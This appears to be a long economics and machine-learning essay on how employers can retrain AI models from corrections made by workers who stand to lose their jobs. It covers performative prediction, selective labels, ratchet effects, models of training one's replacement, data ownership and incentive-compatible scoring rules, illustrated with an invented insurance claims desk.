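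An employer can reduce the swings by retraining more cautiously. If the insurer moves the model only halfway to the mean report each month, then with s = 1.2 the model goes from 60 to 80, 78 and 78.2, and stays there. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a related method that takes one small training step after each deployment. At 78.2, however, the insurer still underpays every claim by more than a fifth.

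### What the settled model has learned

With s = 0.5, the model at 86.7 underpays each claim by $1,333, but no test that the insurer can run on its log will reveal the error. The model is stable and matches the mean report exactly. If the spread of the reports doesn't depend on the model, the model is also performatively optimal, because no model can do better than match the mean. Stability and optimality both compare the model with the reported labels, so a converged model may just match distorted corrections.

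The theorem about stable and optimal models limits only the distance between two models that both fit the reports, so both could still be far from the right payout. The bound can also be very loose. If all figures lie between 0 and 200, the bound in this example is 200, although the two models are identical.

Retraining still reduced the model's error, from 40 points too low to 13.3 too low. In this example, the share of the original error that remains is s/(1 + s), which is a third when s is 0.5 and about a tenth when s is 0.1. Adjusters who push back only a little therefore cause little lasting error, and even with strong pushback the settled model is more accurate than the original.

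The employer can measure the pushback from the log. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that, for models that follow the same kind of formula, two rounds of retraining reveal how strongly the data respond. In the example, the first update raised the model by 40 points and the second lowered it by 20, so s is 20/40, or 0.5. The insurer can then calculate, without waiting, that the model will settle at 86.7. The paper also shows that this method fails if the response changes over time, unless one knows something about how it changes. The response would change over time if adjusters grew more worried each month.

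Even a perfect measurement of s doesn't reveal the right payout. The mean report in the example is 130 − 0.5θ. A desk where the right payout is 110 and adjusters are honest only when θ is 40 produces the same formula, since 110 − 0.5(θ − 40) is also 130 − 0.5θ. The two desks' mean reports would always be the same at any given θ. To tell the desks apart, the insurer needs to know when its adjusters were honest, or to get some true payouts from another source.

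Hardt's broader argument is more hopeful. Labels usually contain a part that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal. For example, a video's quality is part of the stable signal, but the extra views it gets because a platform recommends it are not. Hardt proves that retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions recovers the direction of this signal even when the model's own influence on the labels is much stronger. The predicted values may be wrong, but they still rank the alternatives correctly.

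At the claims desk, the part that doesn't depend on the current model is 130, the right payout of 100 plus half of the old model's 60. The old model's mistakes can therefore also change how claims rank by payout. If the right payout for a second kind of claim is 110 but the old model proposed only 30, then with s = 0.5 its payout settles at 83.3, below the 86.7 for claims that should pay only 100. With s = 1.2, a penalty large enough to stop the swings can leave the model at 64, further from the right payout of 100 than the 78 it reaches through cautious retraining.

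Adding true labels to the training data helps much more against some distortions than others. Hardt applies the theory to language models that train partly on text written by earlier models, and finds that a steady share of real text, however small, eventually brings the model to the real distribution. Machine-written text only repeats what the last model did, so it doesn't counteract the real text. The same is true of labels from adjusters who approve every output. If people with no stake supply 20% of the labels and the adjusters approve the rest, the model rises from 60 to 68, 74.4 and 79.5, and eventually reaches 100. But adjusters who push back introduce a new distortion each month. With s = 0.5 and the same 20% of true labels, the model settles at 88.6 instead of 86.7.

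### Example 2: adjusters who stop correcting

Example 1 tracked the size of the model's mistakes. The next example, also with invented figures, tracks the model's error rate, e, and how many of the errors adjusters let pass. Each round of retraining removes half of the errors that adjusters corrected, and changes in the claims add 2 percentage points to e.

If the adjusters correct everything, the error rate settles at 4%, where retraining removes 2 points and 2 new points arrive.

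Now suppose that the adjusters correct every error while the model is bad, but let more errors pass as it improves. The share they correct is e/0.2, capped at 1, so they correct all errors when the error rate is 20% or more and half of them when it is 10%. The error rate then settles at 8.9%, where they correct about 45% of errors. The log therefore contains corrections on 4% of cases (45% of 8.9%), the same share as at the honest desk.

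| Round | Honest desk: true error rate | Honest desk: cases corrected in the log | Withholding desk: true error rate | Withholding desk: cases corrected in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 9.3% | 4.4% |
| Long run | 4% | 4% | 8.9% | 4% |

The match does not depend on the chosen formula, because once the error rate stops changing, retraining must be removing errors as fast as new ones arrive. Each round adds two percentage points of error, and retraining removes half of what adjusters correct, so adjusters must be correcting 4% of cases. If they caught only one error in ten at every stage, the error rate would settle at 40%, and the log would still contain corrections on 4% of cases.

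Before that point the log is misleading. Corrections fall faster at the withholding desk, which an insurer could easily mistake for a sign that the model is learning quickly. After three rounds, corrections there are below the 5% at which the insurer plans to dismiss half the desk, but the true error rate is 9.7%. At the honest desk, corrections drop below 5% only after the fifth round, when the true error rate is also below 5%.

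Only data from outside the retraining loop, such as an audit set, can show the difference. An audit would find errors in about 4% of cases at one desk and 9% at the other.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this danger, in which a model's results on a sample may not carry over to a wider population because both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample reacts in ways that make the predictions come true, while the population reacts in ways that make them false. A log full of approvals has a similar effect, since each approval counts as confirmation of the model's figure whether or not the claimant got the right amount.

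### Honest people can also leave a model short of the truth

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) comes closest to modelling people who correct an AI system. In it, a company trains each model on decisions that people made with the previous model's help, and never sees the correct answers. The model doesn't change those answers, just as a patient's disease stays the same whatever the software suggests. A bank's model, by contrast, can change the outcome, since a high interest rate can cause a default.

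The result of repeated retraining depends on how good people's decisions are when they work with a model of a given quality. The next model is better if people improve on the current model's answers and worse if they degrade them, so quality can keep falling at a company even while its model matches its staff's decisions perfectly. The process stops at a level of quality where people make the model's answers neither better nor worse. There may be several such levels, and a company that can't check the correct answers can't tell which one it has reached.

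Sühr and colleagues tested part of this with 1,408 people, who chose items of different weights and values to pack into a knapsack with a weight limit. The researchers could compute the best answer to each problem, so they knew how good every decision was. People who saw suggestions from a model that achieved 72% of the best possible value reached 89%. With a 92% model, they reached just under 93%, an improvement on the model too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers therefore estimate that repeated retraining would stop improving the model at about 92%.

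Although these participants had no reason to hold the model back, retraining on their answers would still have left it short of the best answer. This is partly because people sometimes submitted a worse answer than the one suggested, even though the screen showed the value of both. Bonuses of up to £0.20 for each percentage point above 70% made no measurable difference, but the researchers tested them only on people who worked without suggestions. The researchers also trained the models on optimal solutions and never retrained one on participants' answers, so the 92% is a projection.

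A stake would probably lower the stopping point. People with a stake have a reason to add less as the model improves, as the adjusters in Example 2 do, so their contribution would run out sooner.

### When the truth appears for only some cases

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem assumes that the employer sees a label for every case. But a bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call such labels selective, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

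Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that seeing repayment only from accepted applicants can ruin retraining, even when nobody reacts to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay, and 90% of applicants belong to one group and the rest to another. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises the repayment estimate for the small group and lowers it for the large one. With complete data, the best setting is zero. But at any setting above zero, the bank lends only to the small group and sees all of them repay. Retraining then pushes the number to its upper limit. The bank ends up confident in a model that turns away 90% of its good customers, and it has no data that would reveal the mistake.

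Medicine has long had a version of this problem. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, doctors often confirm a diagnosis only in patients they chose to test, so an accuracy estimate based on those patients can be very wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a further difficulty that arises when the person who decides which outcomes are observed, such as a judge who grants bail, knows things that aren't in the record. Its precise estimates require that, among cases with the same recorded information, the chance of observing a label doesn't depend on what the label would be.

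Adjusters who withhold corrections violate this condition directly, because the labels they leave out are the ones that would count against the model. They may also know things about a claim that aren't in the file. Unlike the bank, which has a list of the applicants it rejected, the insurer can't tell from its correction log which labels are missing. Unchecked outputs, unnoticed errors and errors that somebody chose to ignore all look like approvals.

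*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) makes a similar point about software that outlines regions in images, such as organs in a scan, and learns from experts' corrections. Before a correction enters the log, the expert has to see the relevant part of the image, pay attention to it, recognise the error and mark it. Software can record what was on the screen but not what the expert noticed, so a missing correction does not necessarily mean that the expert accepted the outline.

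Valdrighi and colleagues treat the missing labels as uncertain. For each rejected applicant, the bank sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, using accepted applicants with similar records to help narrow the range. It then trains the model to do well even in the worst case within those limits. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a fixed distance of the one that complete data would have produced. In a simulated lending market, the average gap between the limits shrank to about 0.08, and the method came closer than competing methods to matching a lender who sees every label.

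This approach would treat every approved output at the withholding desk in Example 2 as unknown. If workers corrected 4% of cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. That range fairly describes what the insurer knows, but it is too wide to guide a decision. Narrowing it requires an assumption about how much similar cases can differ, and Valdrighi and colleagues note that a bank can't check this assumption using accepted applicants alone. In one test, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random to estimate how much similar cases differ, which again requires data from outside the loop.

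Sporring describes how to measure progress with such outside labels. The employer takes a representative sample of cases, has people label them independently of the training process, and compares the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the correct label. If the old model gave it 25% and the new one 50%, the improvement on that case is a factor of two. Averaging the logarithms of these factors estimates the true improvement. This works even when the right answer is partly a matter of judgement, because that uncertainty affects both models equally and so cancels out.

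### Learning how correctors respond

An employer that knew D(θ) could predict the corrections each possible model would provoke and plan for them instead of retraining blindly. Kehrenberg and colleagues' survey describes a method that Lin and Zrnic proposed for estimating D(θ). The employer deploys a range of models, records the data each one produces, fits a formula for how the data depend on the model, and uses that formula to look for the best model.

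With too little data, the employer may misjudge the numbers in the formula. Collecting more data will fix that, but it won't help if the formula has the wrong shape, for example if an insurer fits a straight line to adjusters who respond to a threshold. One method in the survey guards against this second error by considering a set of possible responses and preparing for the worst of them.

Data from a single model show how people respond to that model but very little about how they would respond to another. To learn what adjusters do when the model gets better or worse, the insurer would therefore have to deploy better and worse versions, and the worse ones would harm real claimants. Monthly retraining would also give it only twelve observations a year, and adjusters may take longer than a month to adapt. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population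 responded to a series of different models. Most experiments in the field add an invented response to an ordinary dataset. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite work in which retraining settled far from the best model, or never settled, under simple and realistic responses.

The problem is easier when people's features stay the same and only the outcomes change, as happens when a school gives extra help to pupils whom a model expects to drop out. Researchers can then estimate how each pupil's outcome depends on the prediction for that pupil. With corrections, the claim files also stay the same while the labels change, but an adjuster who fears for her job reacts to how good the model is overall, not just to its proposal for the claim in front of her. Even if the insurer estimates D(θ) well, it only learns to predict what adjusters will report.

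People can respond only to what they know about a model. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues analyse institutions that show people one model and use another, and prove that an institution can reach a lower loss this way than with any single model. In Example 1, the insurer could keep showing its adjusters the old model, which proposes 60, while training a hidden one on their corrections. The adjusters would see no progress and keep reporting 100, and the hidden model would learn the right payout in one round. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues present such deception as a danger that calls for regulation, and find that an institution's concern for its reputation is not enough to protect people. The deception would also be hard to repeat, because once the insurer replaced half its adjusters with the hidden model, the rest would have little reason to believe what it told them about the next one.

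## Economic models of workers who train their replacement

Economists have long studied the ratchet effect, in which a worker does less than she could because showing how much she can do may bring her a higher target or a lower rate of pay next time. The effect arises because the employer can't commit to ignoring what it learns about her when it sets future terms.

Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) shows how strong the effect can be. In his model, a worker earns a bonus for output above a target, and the employer then moves the next target part of the way towards what she produced. Suppose the bonus is $10 per claim, the target moves halfway each month, and she discounts later pay by 2% a month. An extra claim earns her $10 now, but the higher targets cost her later bonuses worth $9.62 today, so she gains only 38 cents.

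Weitzman took the rule for moving the target as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), let the employer choose new terms after seeing the first period's output. A capable worker may therefore pretend to be less capable, and the employer has to pay her more in the first period to find out what she can do. Gibbons found in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* (1987) that if only the worker knows how hard the job is, and neither side can commit to how it will act in the future, no pay scheme will stop her from restricting output.

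In these models, the employer still needs the worker next month. A worker who corrects an AI system risks losing her job as well as getting a higher target, because her corrections may let the employer do without her.

### What the job is worth

A worker's rent is what her job is worth to her above the next best alternative. Suppose an adjuster earns $1,000 a month more than she could elsewhere. She might lose the job for some unrelated reason, and she values later money less than money now. If these two factors together reduce the value of the extra pay by 2% for each month she has to wait, all her future extra pay is worth $1,000 divided by 0.02, or $50,000. She stands to lose that amount if a better model would certainly end her job.

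The figure depends heavily on the monthly rate. At 4% a month, the same job is worth $25,000. At the 2% rate, an adjuster who plans to retire in two years has about $18,900 to lose.

### Paying a worker to end her own job

Gans and Landry (2026), in *Training Your Replacement*, ask what an employer has to pay a worker to train a system that will end her job. They start from Shapiro and Stiglitz's theory that rents exist because dismissal punishes idling only if the job is better than the alternative.

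The firm first offers a constant wage. The worker can then idle, work in a way the AI system can learn from, or work just as productively while keeping the system from learning, for example by leaving out context. The firm can't enforce cooperation by contract. It can only dismiss a worker it catches idling or obstructing, and it replaces her at once.

The following figures are invented, but the reasoning follows the model. Suppose idling would save an adjuster effort worth $2,500 a month, and the insurer has a 5% chance each month of catching her if she idles. To deter her, 5% of the job's value to her must be at least $2,500, so the job must be worth at least $50,000 to her. At the 2% rate, this requires a wage at least $1,000 a month above the cost of her effort.

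Now suppose that each month she cooperates, there is a 1% chance that training is completed and her job ends. Idling teaches the system nothing, so it saves her the effort and also avoids that 1% chance. To deter her from idling, 5% of the job's value must cover $2,500 plus 1% of the job's value, so the job has to be worth $62,500, and the monthly premium rises from $1,000 to $1,875. The adjuster is better off than she would be without the AI system, even though its purpose is to replace her. If the chance of completion is 2.5% a month, the job has to be worth $100,000.

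The possibility of obstruction separately limits how fast the insurer can automate, even though nobody obstructs in the model's equilibrium. An adjuster who keeps working but hides her reasons saves no effort, so her only gain is keeping the training from finishing. If the insurer catches obstructors at a rate of 3% a month, she will cooperate as long as training finishes at a rate below 3% a month. Above that rate she obstructs, and a higher wage doesn't help, because it increases her loss from completed training as well as from dismissal. The insurer has to train more slowly or get better at catching obstruction. It may choose to train even more slowly than this limit requires, since beyond some point faster training raises the worker's rent by more than it adds to the total gain.

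A system that trains slowly can create a job. Suppose an adjuster's work is worth $3,400 a month. Without AI, the insurer would have to pay her $3,500 to deter idling, so it doesn't hire her. It would hire her at $4,375 to train a system with a 1% monthly chance of completion if the finished system were worth more than $97,500. Gans and Landry also show that a system that trains quickly can eliminate a job without ever automating it. The firm won't pay the higher wage, so it hires nobody, and the system has nobody to learn from.

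These results assume that the firm pays only wages. They change if the firm also promises a completion payment, which the worker gets when the system has been successfully trained. If the insurer promises $50,000, the adjuster loses a job worth $50,000 on completion and gets the same amount in cash. She no longer has a reason to delay, her premium goes back to $1,000 a month, and the insurer can train as fast as the technology allows. With a 1% chance of completion each month, the promise costs the insurer $500 a month on average, which is less than the extra $875 for the higher wage. Gans and Landry find that a smaller payment also allows faster training.

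The promise of payment is hard to make credible, because a firm can avoid paying by denying that this particular worker's cooperation completed the system. The model also assumes that the system learns everything from one worker. In a team of twelve adjusters, one who obstructs the training only slows it down.

### Bargaining after the system has learned

In Gans and Landry's model, the worker agrees on her pay before the system has learned anything. In practice, employers and workers often renegotiate later, when the employer may need the worker less. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, model this with one firm, several workers and two periods. In each period, the firm bargains with each worker over employment and pay, and each worker then decides how much of her knowledge to use where the firm can record it. The firm trains an AI system on the first period's records. The contract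 can't specify how much knowledge a worker should contribute, because the firm doesn't know what she knows. Neither side can commit in advance to the second period's terms.

Suppose two adjusters each produce work worth 100 per period, and each splits the gain from her employment equally with the firm. Without AI, both earn 50 in each period. Then suppose the AI system can do either job at 60% of the level of whichever adjuster contributed more. If both contribute everything, the firm can get 60 from an unfilled job by using the system. Employing an adjuster then adds only 40, so she earns 20 in the second period.

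If both use only half of their knowledge, the system is worth 30 and the second wage is 35. But their work in the first period is also worth only half as much, and a firm that expects this pays them less from the start. Workers can therefore lose pay in both periods, first because they withhold knowledge and later because of AI. In the extreme case, where hiding knowledge costs nothing, workers contribute nothing, the system learns nothing, and the firm and its workers are both worse off than without AI. The firm would gain if it could commit never to train on its workers' data.

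Nobody loses a job in these equilibria. The workers withhold only to protect their pay, so promising them job security would not stop them.

A worker's incentive to contribute also depends on how much her colleagues contribute. Once one adjuster in the example has contributed everything, the other can't raise her own second wage by hiding what she knows, so she has no reason to bother hiding it. Cullen and colleagues prove more generally that when workers' knowledge overlaps, each has more reason to contribute the more the others have contributed. People at one desk may therefore keep sharing freely while people at a similar desk keep holding back.

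Gans and Landry point out that wages could rise while a system learns, as in their model, and fall once it has learned, as in Cullen and colleagues' model. In *Labor as Capital*, withholding lowers current output, as when an adjuster lets a wrong payout through, but in *Training Your Replacement* output stays the same, as when the adjuster corrects the figure but leaves out the building rule that explains it. Workers who correct an AI system can do either, and the second is harder for an employer to notice.

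### Who owns the data

Cullen and colleagues then give each worker the right to sell or refuse the use of her own data in the second period. Workers no longer have a reason to withhold data, since the firm can't use it without their agreement. Individual ownership was also the most popular policy in the researchers' survey experiment.

Selling their data can still leave all workers worse off than if AI did not exist, because each worker's sale weakens the others' position and none of them takes that into account. If one adjuster in the example refuses to sell, the firm can train an equally good system on the other's data. Each adjuster's data are therefore worth nothing to the firm, and each adjuster's wage is 20 instead of 50. If the system were good enough to produce 120 in each job, both would get nothing, even though the system had learned everything from them.

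Collective ownership removes this problem. If the two adjusters bargain together over both wages and data, the firm gets no data unless it reaches an agreement with them. With the system that produces 60, they keep 50 each. With the one that produces 120, the total is 240, and an equal split between the firm and the workers gives each adjuster 60. In the model, this arrangement leads workers to share all their knowledge and leaves both sides better off than without AI. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that a March 2026 version of the paper reaches the same conclusion.

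The model leaves out conflicts among workers, which may be serious. An experienced adjuster may think her corrections deserve a larger share than a beginner's, and somebody who plans to leave soon may prefer cash now to higher wages later. The model also assumes that everybody can see how much knowledge each worker contributed before the second round of bargaining. An insurer can't see this from its correction log, so it wouldn't know what the data were worth. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* argues for joint bargaining by people whose information AI companies use. It calls for better methods of estimating the value of data and for trusted intermediaries to represent those people.

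### When a better AI raises the worker's pay

Some workers gain by training an AI system. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) studies an "AI twin", a system that learns to reproduce one person's work. A manager offers the twin, and the worker decides how much to train it. The manager sees how much the worker has trained it, then either uses the twin alone or offers the worker a contract. The contract can reward good results but not effort, which the manager can't observe.

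Suppose working hard costs the worker 10. With an untrained twin, she gets a good result 80% of the time if she works hard and 40% of the time if she leaves the job to the twin. Effort raises her chance of success by 40 percentage points, so a bonus of 25 for a good result is just enough to make it worthwhile. She earns the bonus 80% of the time, for an average of 20. After the cost of her effort, she is left with 10.

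If training raises the two chances to 90% and 60%, effort adds only 30 percentage points, so the bonus has to be 33.3 and she is left with 20. But if training raises them to 90% and 40%, the bonus falls to 20 and she is left with 8. She gains if the twin improves faster on its own than in combination with her, because a good result is then weaker evidence that she worked hard, and the manager has to pay her more to work hard.

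This gain has two limits. If training also makes the work easier, her pay falls. When the chances rise to 90% and 60%, cutting the cost of effort from 10 to 5 reduces her gain from 20 back to 10. The manager may also stop employing her if the twin gets too good. With the untrained twin, the manager keeps her as long as a good result is worth at least 50 more than a bad one. After training to 90% and 60%, it has to be worth at least 100 more. A worker whose good results are worth 80 more would therefore lose her job by training the twin. Wu and Sundararajan conclude that the risk of replacement is greatest where quality matters least to the manager.

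A worker who thinks only about the present trains the twin as much as she can because it immediately makes her work easier, and she may not notice the danger until the next contract. Wu and Sundararajan find that such workers are most likely to be replaced in the jobs where training brings the largest immediate benefits. These workers are safer if the twin gets worse without new human input, for example because products or customers' needs change. A firm that dismisses its workers too quickly may then regret it.

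Workers who correct an AI system are unlikely to gain this way. A better claims model mostly reduces an adjuster's effort, which lowers her pay in Wu and Sundararajan's model. They also assume that training costs the worker nothing and that the manager can see how much she has done. An insurer can count an adjuster's corrections, but it can't see how much she has held back.

### Teaching in instalments

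A firm and an expert who don't trust each other can exchange money for knowledge a little at a time. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (Kuang, Liu and Wei, 2025) studies a firm that wants an expert to teach a human novice who will later take some of the expert's work. In each period, the firm pays the expert, who then decides how much to teach. The firm finds out only in the next period what the novice has learned. They can't write an enforceable contract because a court can't measure knowledge. If the expert taught everything at once, the firm would have no reason to pay him afterwards, and if it paid everything in advance, he would have no reason to teach.

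Suppose a full transfer would cost the expert $50,000 in future earnings and be worth $80,000 to the firm, and that both amounts grow in proportion to what the novice knows. Ignoring the short delay between lessons, the best arrangement for the firm works like this:

1. The expert first teaches 37.5% of what he knows, without any payment in advance.
2. Once the firm has verified this, it pays him $18,750, which is what the lesson will cost him in future earnings.
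3. The expert then teaches another 23.4%, which is worth $18,750 to the firm. The firm is therefore just willing to pay for the first lesson to get the second.
4. Each later lesson is 62.5% as large as the one before it, and the firm pays for it in the same way.

After five lessons, the novice knows about 90%, and the rest follows ever more slowly.

In the general model, the outcome depends on how patient the two sides are. If they are very impatient, the expert teaches nothing. If they are moderately patient, the expert never teaches everything, because the firm would rather not pay what the last lessons would require. If they are more patient, the expert eventually teaches everything, but still gradually.

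Kuang and colleagues compare this with the joint venture that General Motors formed with the Chinese carmaker SAIC in 1997. SAIC used what it had learned to launch its own brand in 2006, but General Motors was still withholding some key technologies in 2012.

In an extension of the model where experts retire, the expert teaches the novice everything by the time he leaves, because the novice can't hurt him after that. An insurer might get its best corrections from adjusters close to retirement, if they are willing to make the effort.

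The arrangement works only if the firm can verify each lesson. An insurer could measure each new model's progress on an audit set, but this would show only what its adjusters had taught the model as a group, so an adjuster who withheld her corrections would be paid for her colleagues' work.

### One corrector among a thousand

In three of these four models, a single expert decides how much the AI system or the novice learns. Many companies instead train a system on corrections from hundreds of people. Suppose a better system would end the jobs of 1,000 correctors, each of whom would lose $50,000. If one of them can lower the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points through bad corrections, she saves only $50 on average. A 0.1% chance of being caught and dismissed would cost her just as much.

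Fifty dollars is also less than two hours' pay at $30 an hour. A corrector who saves five minutes a day by approving outputs without reading them saves $50 worth of time in about a month, which is as much as she could gain by protecting her job. So if a large group of correctors produces a poor log, haste is a more likely explanation than strategy, unless one of the following conditions holds.

One is that the group is small. At a desk of twelve, a twelfth of $50,000 is about $4,200, which is worth some risk. Group size here means the number of people who teach the system the same thing, not the number the company employs. If only one adjuster handles claims for damaged boats, she supplies all the labels for those claims and can keep the model bad at them on her own. She has less control if the model can learn about boats from other claims. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which models how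 workers across an economy train their own replacements, finds that the speed of automation depends on such spillovers between tasks.

Coordination also changes the calculation. If all 1,000 correctors hold back and this saves their jobs, each keeps $50,000. But each would do slightly better by correcting fully while the other 999 held back, because she would avoid the risk of being caught. The group therefore needs a way to ensure that its members hold back, such as a union or a shared norm that nobody corrects more than necessary.

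Finally, people care about things other than money. Anger at an employer can easily outweigh $50, and so can concern for a claimant who would be underpaid. The models predict that lone correctors will mostly be honest, but they leave out both motives, so lone correctors could be more or less honest than predicted.

### Comparing the remedies

Completion payments compensate workers directly for what they stand to lose, but the cost depends on how many are at risk. Suppose the insurer plans to dismiss six of its twelve adjusters, all equally at risk and each with a rent of $50,000. Each adjuster's expected loss is $25,000, so paying all twelve that amount on completion costs $300,000. If the dismissals save $36,000 a month, the insurer recovers this in just over eight months. For 1,000 correctors who would all lose their jobs, the payments would cost $50 million. If these correctors act alone,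 each has only a $50 incentive to distort corrections. A small reward for accurate corrections would then be enough if the employer could check them, but it would not be enough if the correctors could coordinate.

The insurer also has to define when training is complete. If it pays when the override rate in the correction log falls below 5%, the adjusters can collect the money by approving everything. If it pays when the error rate on an audit set falls below 5%, it has an incentive to overstate that rate. An outside auditor would help. Depositing the money in advance would also help, but only if the insurer doesn't get it back when training fails. Payments for each verified improvement, as in Kuang and colleagues' model, require less trust because less money is at risk at any time.

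A job guarantee is easier to verify, since everyone can see whether the insurer has dismissed people. It has to allow dismissal for idling or dishonest corrections, because otherwise it would remove the penalty that keeps people working. It also has to cover pay, or workers will still withhold knowledge to protect their wages, as they do in Cullen and colleagues' model. The employer gives up much of the saving, at least for a time. If the insurer shrinks its desk only by not replacing people who leave, and 1% leave each month, the desk will take almost six years to halve.

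With a profit share, correctors earn more as the system improves, so nobody has to decide when training is complete. But the share has to be large enough that, for a worker who stands to lose $50,000, the improvement adds $50,000 to its value. A smaller share offsets only part of the loss. Profit sharing also gives an individual corrector little reason to make an extra effort, because in a group of 1,000 she has about as little effect on the profit as on the threat to her job. Wu and Sundararajan suggest giving workers part ownership of the AI system they train, but warn that this could be costly and that it would be hard to establish who contributed what.

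With data rights, the worker relies on something she already owns instead of the employer's promise. This deals with the commitment problem if she can still refuse to let the employer use her data after it has seen what they are worth. But under monthly retraining, each correction enters the model within weeks, so a right to refuse later helps little unless the employer can remove the correction's influence or has to stop using the model. Individual rights also do little for workers whose knowledge overlaps, because the employer can buy the same knowledge from someone else. They most help specialists, such as the adjuster who handles boat claims.

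Collective rights give the other adjusters a similar position, but they have a drawback for the employer. Workers who can sell their corrections as a group can also withhold them, which raises the stake that each of the 1,000 correctors can protect from $50 to $50,000. Cullen and colleagues' favourable result depends on the two sides reaching an agreement. If they don't, the employer faces an organised group with a strong reason to keep the system from learning.

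## Paying for and checking reports from people with a stake

A completion payment or a job guarantee changes what a corrector loses when the system improves. An employer can also pay for each correction according to its accuracy, but it then needs something to compare the correction with, such as a later outcome, a colleague's answer or the judgement of someone with no stake.

### Scoring rules

Suppose the insurer asks an adjuster how likely it is that the model's payout on a claim is wrong, and later finds out whether it was. A scoring rule sets her pay based on the probability she stated and the outcome. The rule is proper if she can never expect to earn more by stating a probability she doesn't believe, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers her expected pay.

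The quadratic rule is strictly proper. It pays a fixed sum minus an amount proportional to the squared gap between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the payout was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose the fixed sum and the largest deduction are both $100, and the adjuster believes the payout has a 70% chance of being wrong. If she reports 70%, she loses $9 when it is wrong and $49 when it is right, so she expects to keep $79. If she reports 50%, she loses $25 either way and keeps $75. If she reports 100%, she expects to keep $70. In general, a report that differs from her belief by δ costs her aδ² on average, where a is the largest deduction.

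The rule also works for dollar figures. If her pay falls with the squared difference between her figure and the claim's true value, she does best by entering her honest average estimate.

### Adding a stake

Now suppose the adjuster also gains b dollars for each unit of shading, because a worse model protects her job. Here δ runs from 0, an honest report, to 1, where she is certain that a payout is wrong and reports that it is certainly right. Shading by δ brings her bδ − aδ². Each further bit of shading adds b and costs 2aδ, so she stops where the two are equal, at

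δ = b/(2a).

If losing the job would cost her $50,000, and one full misreport lowers her chance of losing it by 0.0001, then b is $5. The table shows how much she shades her report under scores of different sizes.

| Largest deduction per claim (a) | Shading (δ) | Most the insurer could pay on 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 1 (a full misreport) | $2,500 |
| $5 | 0.5 | $5,000 |
| $25 | 0.1 | $25,000 |
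| $250 | 0.01 | $250,000 |

A larger score reduces shading but never eliminates it, because the cost of shading grows with the square of δ while the gain grows in proportion to δ. When δ is small enough, the gain therefore exceeds the cost. If a is $25, for example, shading by a hundredth of a unit costs the adjuster a quarter of a cent and gains her five cents.

A payment that cancels b removes the adjuster's incentive to understate the model's errors. She loses $5 for reporting that the model is certainly wrong, and proportionately less for reporting a lower probability. If the insurer pays her $5 times the probability she reports, on top of the score, the payment offsets this loss and even a small score makes honesty her best choice. But an adjuster who is about to retire has no stake to cancel, so the same payment gives her a reason to exaggerate. When a is $25, she overstates the probability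 of an error by 0.1. The insurer therefore has to know roughly what each adjuster stands to lose.

### Experts who care about the decision

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) worked out the general form of such payments. In one example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor books it.

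Suppose the mayor books the hall when the forecast is 50% or more, and the booking is worth $10 to the forecaster. The mayor pays her by the quadratic rule, with a maximum deduction of $100. If she believes the chance of rain is 40%, reporting 50% costs her $1 on average and gains her $10. She will lie this way whenever she believes the chance is between about 18% and 50%.

The remedy is to deduct $10 from her pay whenever the mayor books the hall. She then gains nothing from the booking, so she reports 40%. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty the best choice only if it pays a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision taken. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the 50% threshold in advance, as long as the forecaster can check afterwards which decision the mayor took. Hiding the threshold while using an ordinary scoring rule would reduce lying but not eliminate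 it.

An expert may refuse to take part if the deductions are too large. The mayor could instead pay her $10 when the ceremony goes to the park, which keeps the same difference in her payment between the two decisions. An insurer would have to use this second version, for example as a completion payment, since it can hardly charge adjusters $50,000 for keeping their jobs. Where that would cost too much, Boutilier suggests asking experts whose interests agree with the decision-maker's or are small by comparison.

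The method does not require the insurer to know the stake exactly. If the insurer knows only that a job is worth between $45,000 and $55,000 to an adjuster, and compensates her at the midpoint, she can gain at most $5,000 by lying. Boutilier also shows that the damage is limited, because the only lies worth telling are close to the threshold, where the decision-maker is nearly indifferent between the two decisions. The score should therefore penalize misreports most heavily there.

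### When the employer doesn't know the stake

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, assume that experts' stakes are private and reach a much less favourable result. No finite budget can guarantee that experts won't manipulate a decision that depends at all on their reports. For small stakes, the unavoidable distortion grows with the ratio of the experts' combined stake to the budget, and with how strongly the decision responds to their reports.

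Decisions that jump at a threshold are especially easy to exploit. A distortion of at least a sixteenth of the jump remains possible, however large the budget and however small the stake. An insurer creates such a jump if it plans to dismiss six adjusters once the error rate drops below 5%. Dismissing them in smaller steps would lower the minimum distortion. For decisions that change smoothly, Wüthrich and colleagues design a payment rule that concentrates the budget where reports influence the decision most, and they prove that it is close to optimal for one broad family of decisions.

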